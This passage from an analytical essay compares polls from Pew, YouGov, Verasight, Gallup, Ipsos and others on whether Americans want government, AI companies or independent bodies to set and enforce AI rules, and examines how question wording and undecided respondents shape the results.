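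The Ada Lovelace Institute, another British organisation, researches the effects of data and AI on society and has asked more directly about who should oversee AI. It reports that 89% of the public support an independent regulator. Strong support is plausible, since regulators had almost 30 points more trust than the government in the tracker's 2024 results. Those results also suggest that the public would be less supportive of oversight by ministers. People who want a regulator independent of the companies may also want it to be independent of the government.

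### From distrust of companies to government in charge

Pew's 2026 survey found more doubt about the government than about AI companies in both parties. Among Democrats, 74% doubted the government and 65% the companies; among Republicans, 61% and 53% did. Distrust of the companies therefore does not by itself show that people want the government to take over, though campaigners often treat it as evidence of that. If people simply gave the rules to whichever side they doubted less, Democrats and Republicans would both favor the companies. Yet when the AI Policy Institute made voters choose a few months later, they preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%.

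These results are compatible because Pew asked separately whether the government can regulate effectively and whether companies will behave responsibly. A person may doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still not want AI companies to regulate themselves.

Low confidence in government can also reflect opposite worries. One person might expect officials to write clumsy rules that hold back useful products, while another might expect them to write no rules at all. Both would tell Pew they lack confidence, but only the first has a reason to prefer self-regulation.

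There is good evidence that many Americans, especially Democrats, are in the second group. The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran an earlier wave of its survey in February and March 2026, starting on the same day as Pew's, and found that 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 74% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. If both samples represent the same population, at least half of Democrats (77 + 74 − 100 = 51%) held both views.

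The differences between the parties support this reading. In 2024 Democrats were more confident than Republicans in government regulation and also more worried that it would not go far enough. By 2026 they were the less confident party, but they still wanted more regulation than Republicans did. By June and July, 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little, compared with 58% of Republicans.

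*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar combination in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A teacher in Utah complained to the reporters that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want".

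International figures suggest that Americans are unusually doubtful about their government. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI, compared with an average of 54% across countries. The American figure is consistent with the 67% in Pew's survey who lacked confidence. The 31% is not the share of Americans who want government rules, since more than twice as many thought the government had done too little.

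Pew's 2023 privacy survey shows that people can distrust companies and still want them to take on much of the responsibility. When asked who should protect children's privacy online, 59% said technology companies should have a great deal of responsibility, and 46% said the same of the government. Someone who distrusts AI companies might likewise want them to do the safety testing, with an outsider checking the results, although a duty to protect children is different from a right to write the rules.

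"Government" can also mean several bodies. In its February and March wave, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

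## Who should set the rules: YouGov, Gallup, Verasight and campaign polls

The share of US adult citizens who want more regulation of AI rose from 58% in February 2023 to 79% in March 2026, according to surveys by the firm YouGov. Both surveys asked whether each industry on a long list should be more or less regulated. In *Regulation of Industries* (2023), 33% wanted AI much more regulated and 25% somewhat more. In *Industry Regulation* (2026), the figures were 59% and 20%.

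Each respondent saw only part of the list, so 874 people answered about AI in 2023 and 683 in 2026. Judging by the spread of the published weights, the margins of error for those groups are about 4 and 5 points, far smaller than the change. For other industries on the list, the share wanting much more regulation rose from 39% to 40% for firearms, 36% to 37% for pharmaceuticals and 20% to 24% for technology in general, so a general increase in support for regulation can't explain the rise for AI. The AI figure rose from 32% to 69% among Democrats and from 35% to 57% among Republicans.

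People who want more regulation could have in mind an act of Congress, state laws or a binding industry code, and they do not necessarily trust the government. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 citizens in February and March, 67% wanted technology companies more regulated. While 47% trusted technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, only 37% trusted the U.S. government to do so and 22% trusted politicians. Since 63% did not express that trust in the government, at least 30% (67 + 63 − 100) wanted more regulation without expressing it. The trust question was about using technology rather than regulating it, so some respondents may have been thinking of government surveillance, but the result fits Pew's finding of low confidence in government.

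### Congress, the states or the companies

The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, published an early poll on whether Congress or technology companies should be the driving force behind AI policy. Change Research's *Tech Oversight Project* (2023) reports the answers of 1,208 registered voters surveyed online around the start of May. Forty-one percent chose Congress, 20% chose technology companies and 39% were not sure.

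Each option included a reason, that Congress "represents the public interest" or that the companies have "deep expertise". Only the option for Congress also included a criticism of the other side, a warning against rules "driven solely by the profit motives of technology companies". Even with this favorable wording, well under half of respondents chose Congress. In the next question, 54% wanted Congress to take swift action on AI, so at least 13% wanted it to act but had not chosen it as the driving force.

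The group's website also carries Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), a June survey of 541 registered voters by text message and landline. Asked whom they trusted most to make decisions on tech policy, including AI, 24% chose the federal government, 28% state governments and 7% "big tech executives", while 41% were not sure. The 7% probably understates support for the industry, because that option named executives rather than institutions, as the government options did. Respondents had also just rated five technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, whom 74% viewed unfavourably.

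The industry did much better in a Fox News poll of 1,001 randomly sampled voters that December. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28% thought the tech industry should oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first only because support for government, 61% in total, was split among three options. These answers account for nearly all the voters polled, so some people who would have told Public Policy Polling they were not sure probably chose an option here.

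### Verasight on disputes and motives

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Verasight sponsored the poll itself, so no campaign group or trade association chose the questions. It recruits its panel through random address sampling, random text messages and online recruitment, so the panel falls between probability-based and opt-in.

One question asked for people's general view of safety disputes between the government and AI companies. Forty-nine percent chose "The government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree". Sixteen percent preferred that companies have the final say, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and 35% were not sure. (The 16% comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026); the full survey report rounds it to 15%.)

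If anything, this wording favours the companies, because only their option includes a reason. But the questions just before it probably biased respondents against the companies by asking how concerned they were about AI-assisted bioweapons, cyberattacks and AI that humans can't shut down. Between 85% and 90% were at least somewhat concerned about each.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought the government should have the final say. The parties differed more over a real case, a public dispute at the time between the AI company Anthropic and the government over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of people chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Among Republicans, 38% chose the government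 and 9% chose Anthropic. Many people who have a view about such disputes in general therefore seem to have no view about this one.

Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry.

| What respondents thought of the companies' proposals | Share |
|---|---|
| Mainly meant to help the companies, through rules that "favor established players and block competition" | 43% |
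| Mainly meant to protect the public, by companies "genuinely trying to prevent harm" | 9% |
| "equally motivated by public interest and company self-interest" | 15% |
| Not sure, or not enough information | 33% |

The answer options are fairly balanced, with a middle option and one for people who haven't followed the subject. The first two are not quite equal, though. The first gives a specific theory, that big firms use regulation to keep out smaller rivals, which may have persuaded people who had never considered it. To choose the second, respondents had to believe that the companies are "genuinely" trying to prevent harm, which is a high bar for any business. Softer wording might have moved some respondents from the first option to the third, but a great many would have to move to close the 34-point gap between self-interest and public protection.

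The question wasn't about a particular proposal, so the answers are general impressions of the companies' motives. A rule can also both benefit a company and protect the public. For example, a large developer may welcome mandatory safety testing because smaller rivals can't afford it, and the testing may still catch dangerous models. The 43% who suspected self-interest could still support such a rule.

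In the same survey, 81% supported letting the federal government stop a company from releasing an AI system "found to pose a risk", far more than the 49% who would give it the final say. Support for blocking releases was higher because Verasight offered no "not sure" option on that question and because the wording assumes that someone has already established the risk. The 49% comes from a question about whose judgement should prevail when the two sides disagree, so it is the better guide to how many people want the government as judge.

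### Comparing the polls without the undecided

The share of undecided respondents varies so much between these polls that it helps to compare only the people who took a side. In the Change Research poll, 67% of those people chose government, or 41/(41 + 20). The table shows the same calculation for Verasight and for the AI Policy Institute's 62% to 24% result on government-led standards.

| Poll | Role in question | Government | Companies | Not sure | Government's share without "not sure" |
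|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, 2023 | Driving force behind AI policy | 41% | 20% | 39% | 67% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Final say in safety disputes | 49% | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Writing standards and checking compliance | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |

The three results now look much closer, at between two-thirds and three-quarters for government. But the calculation assumes the undecided would divide in the same proportions as everyone else. If they split evenly instead, government's share would be about 61% in the Change Research poll, 67% in Verasight's and 69% in the AI Policy Institute's, and Verasight's would no longer be the highest. If they all chose the companies, government would keep a majority only in the AI Policy Institute's poll, with 62%, compared with 49% in Verasight's and 41% in Change Research's.

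Verasight's results by age offer some support for the proportional assumption. 22% of adults under 30 were unsure who should have the final say, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64, yet about 75% of those who took a side in each group chose government. This evidence is weak because the groups differ in many other ways, and undecided people of any age may not want to choose.

The wordings also differ. "Congress" is narrower and more partisan than "the government". The Verasight result is compatible with a large role for companies in drafting rules, because a company could write every safety standard and still have to accept an official's final say in a dispute. In the AI Policy Institute's question, the government would do both the drafting and the checking. The polls also covered registered voters, all adults and likely voters respectively. The rise from 67% to 75% therefore doesn't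 show that opinion moved towards government between 2023 and 2026. The three-point gap between the two 2026 polls is within sampling error.

### How much of a role people give the companies

Each of those three questions offered a choice between two sides. Support for a company role is much higher when people can choose more than one rule-maker. Gallup surveyed Americans in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 54% thought the government should create rules for companies developing AI, 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set of rules, and only 16% wanted to let each company write its own.

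These figures add up to 123%, so many respondents chose more than one answer, and at least 7% (54 + 53 − 100) chose both the government and shared company rules. The 53% shows that about half the public accepts companies as joint authors of standards, but not that they prefer industry to government. A question that made respondents choose between the two would miss support for this arrangement.

Gallup asked separately who should run safety tests before AI systems are released. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to run them, 48% the government and 37% each company. About half the public would let companies write rules together, but fewer want them to test their own systems.

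A Fox News poll from May 2026 shows the same pattern. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% of voters would give a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI to the tech industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. Five months earlier, when voters had to pick a single overseer, only 28% picked the industry.

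The best-known evidence of public support for self-regulation is an Ipsos poll of 1,008 adults from April 2023. Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023) reports that 53% said the companies developing AI were responsible for limiting its risks, and 44% said the government was. The sample came from a probability-based panel, and the nine-point gap is somewhat larger than chance would explain. Ipsos' *How do Americans feel about Generative AI?* concluded that Americans "want businesses to regulate AI".

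The options, as Ipsos describes them, do not support that conclusion. The company's responsibility was to "develop AI to minimize harm", and the government's was to "set the rules and limit the risks". Someone can expect carmakers to build safe cars and also expect the government to run crash tests, but respondents had to choose one option. Many of the 53% may have held companies responsible for making AI safe without wanting them to set the rules.

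Other answers in the survey make that reading more likely. Three-quarters of respondents had little or no trust in the companies to develop AI with the public's well-being in mind. Three-quarters also saw unchecked AI development as a greater threat than government intervention that slows progress, while 21% saw the intervention as the greater threat. Chris Jackson of Ipsos told Marketing Dive (2023) that the public's view "seems contradictory", since people want the private sector to police itself but don't trust it to. Much of the contradiction disappears if respondents meant only that the private sector has a duty to police itself.

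Polls that the industry pays for add little support for self-regulation. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, sponsored the *National Tech Attitudes Survey* (2025), which polled 2,020 registered voters in April 2025. The survey deals mainly with whether the government should break up large technology companies and has no question about who should set the rules for AI. Its questions are at least as loaded as those of the campaign groups. Respondents judged a series of statements against breaking up or punishing American tech companies, and none in favor. In the survey, 51% supported antitrust action against large businesses in general, but only 25% chose to continue "the Biden administration's antitrust efforts" when the alternative was letting tech companies grow and improve their products.

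One open-ended question in the survey is more useful because respondents answered in their own words. When TechNet's pollsters asked what the government's most important priority for the tech industry should be, 27% named consumer protection, safety or privacy, and 11% mentioned regulation in general. Only 3% named deregulation or avoiding too much regulation.

Anthropic has also surveyed nearly 52,000 people. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that 15% of them trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while over 70% wanted government regulation. The second finding suits Anthropic's public position, since the company has proposed regulations itself, but the first reflects poorly on AI companies, including Anthropic.

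### Support after hearing both sides

Most of these polls gave respondents no more than a sentence or two of argument. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from both sides review this material beforehand. The program surveyed 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels in July and August 2025.

One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests before anyone can use them. The government, or an independent body it approves, would run the tests. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation, alternates five arguments for this proposal with five against. Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found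 each opposing one convincing. The opposing argument that the private sector can address risks faster than the government convinced 64%. The most convincing objection, at 69%, was that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could build their own political bias into the tests.

After reading all ten arguments, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports support of 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats, and 81% overall in a similar 2024 survey. A second proposal, to let the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix problems, had 78% support.

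Support was therefore high even among people who had just read strong objections. It is unknown how much the objections reduced support, because respondents gave their verdict on pre-testing only at the end. The final question also had no "not sure" option, and some of the support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9% of respondents favoured a measure they considered no better than tolerable.

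The briefing may have helped the proposal too. Before the arguments, respondents read that some AI programs had broken regulations or treated groups unfairly, and that the government already requires tests of new drugs. However, the final argument, the one about bureaucrats, was against the proposal.

The 79% also doesn't measure support for government testing alone, since an independent body could run the tests. But at least 48% of respondents (69 + 79 − 100) found the warning about bureaucratic power convincing and still favoured the proposal. Among Republicans, 73% found the warning convincing and 84% favoured the proposal, so at least 57% did both.
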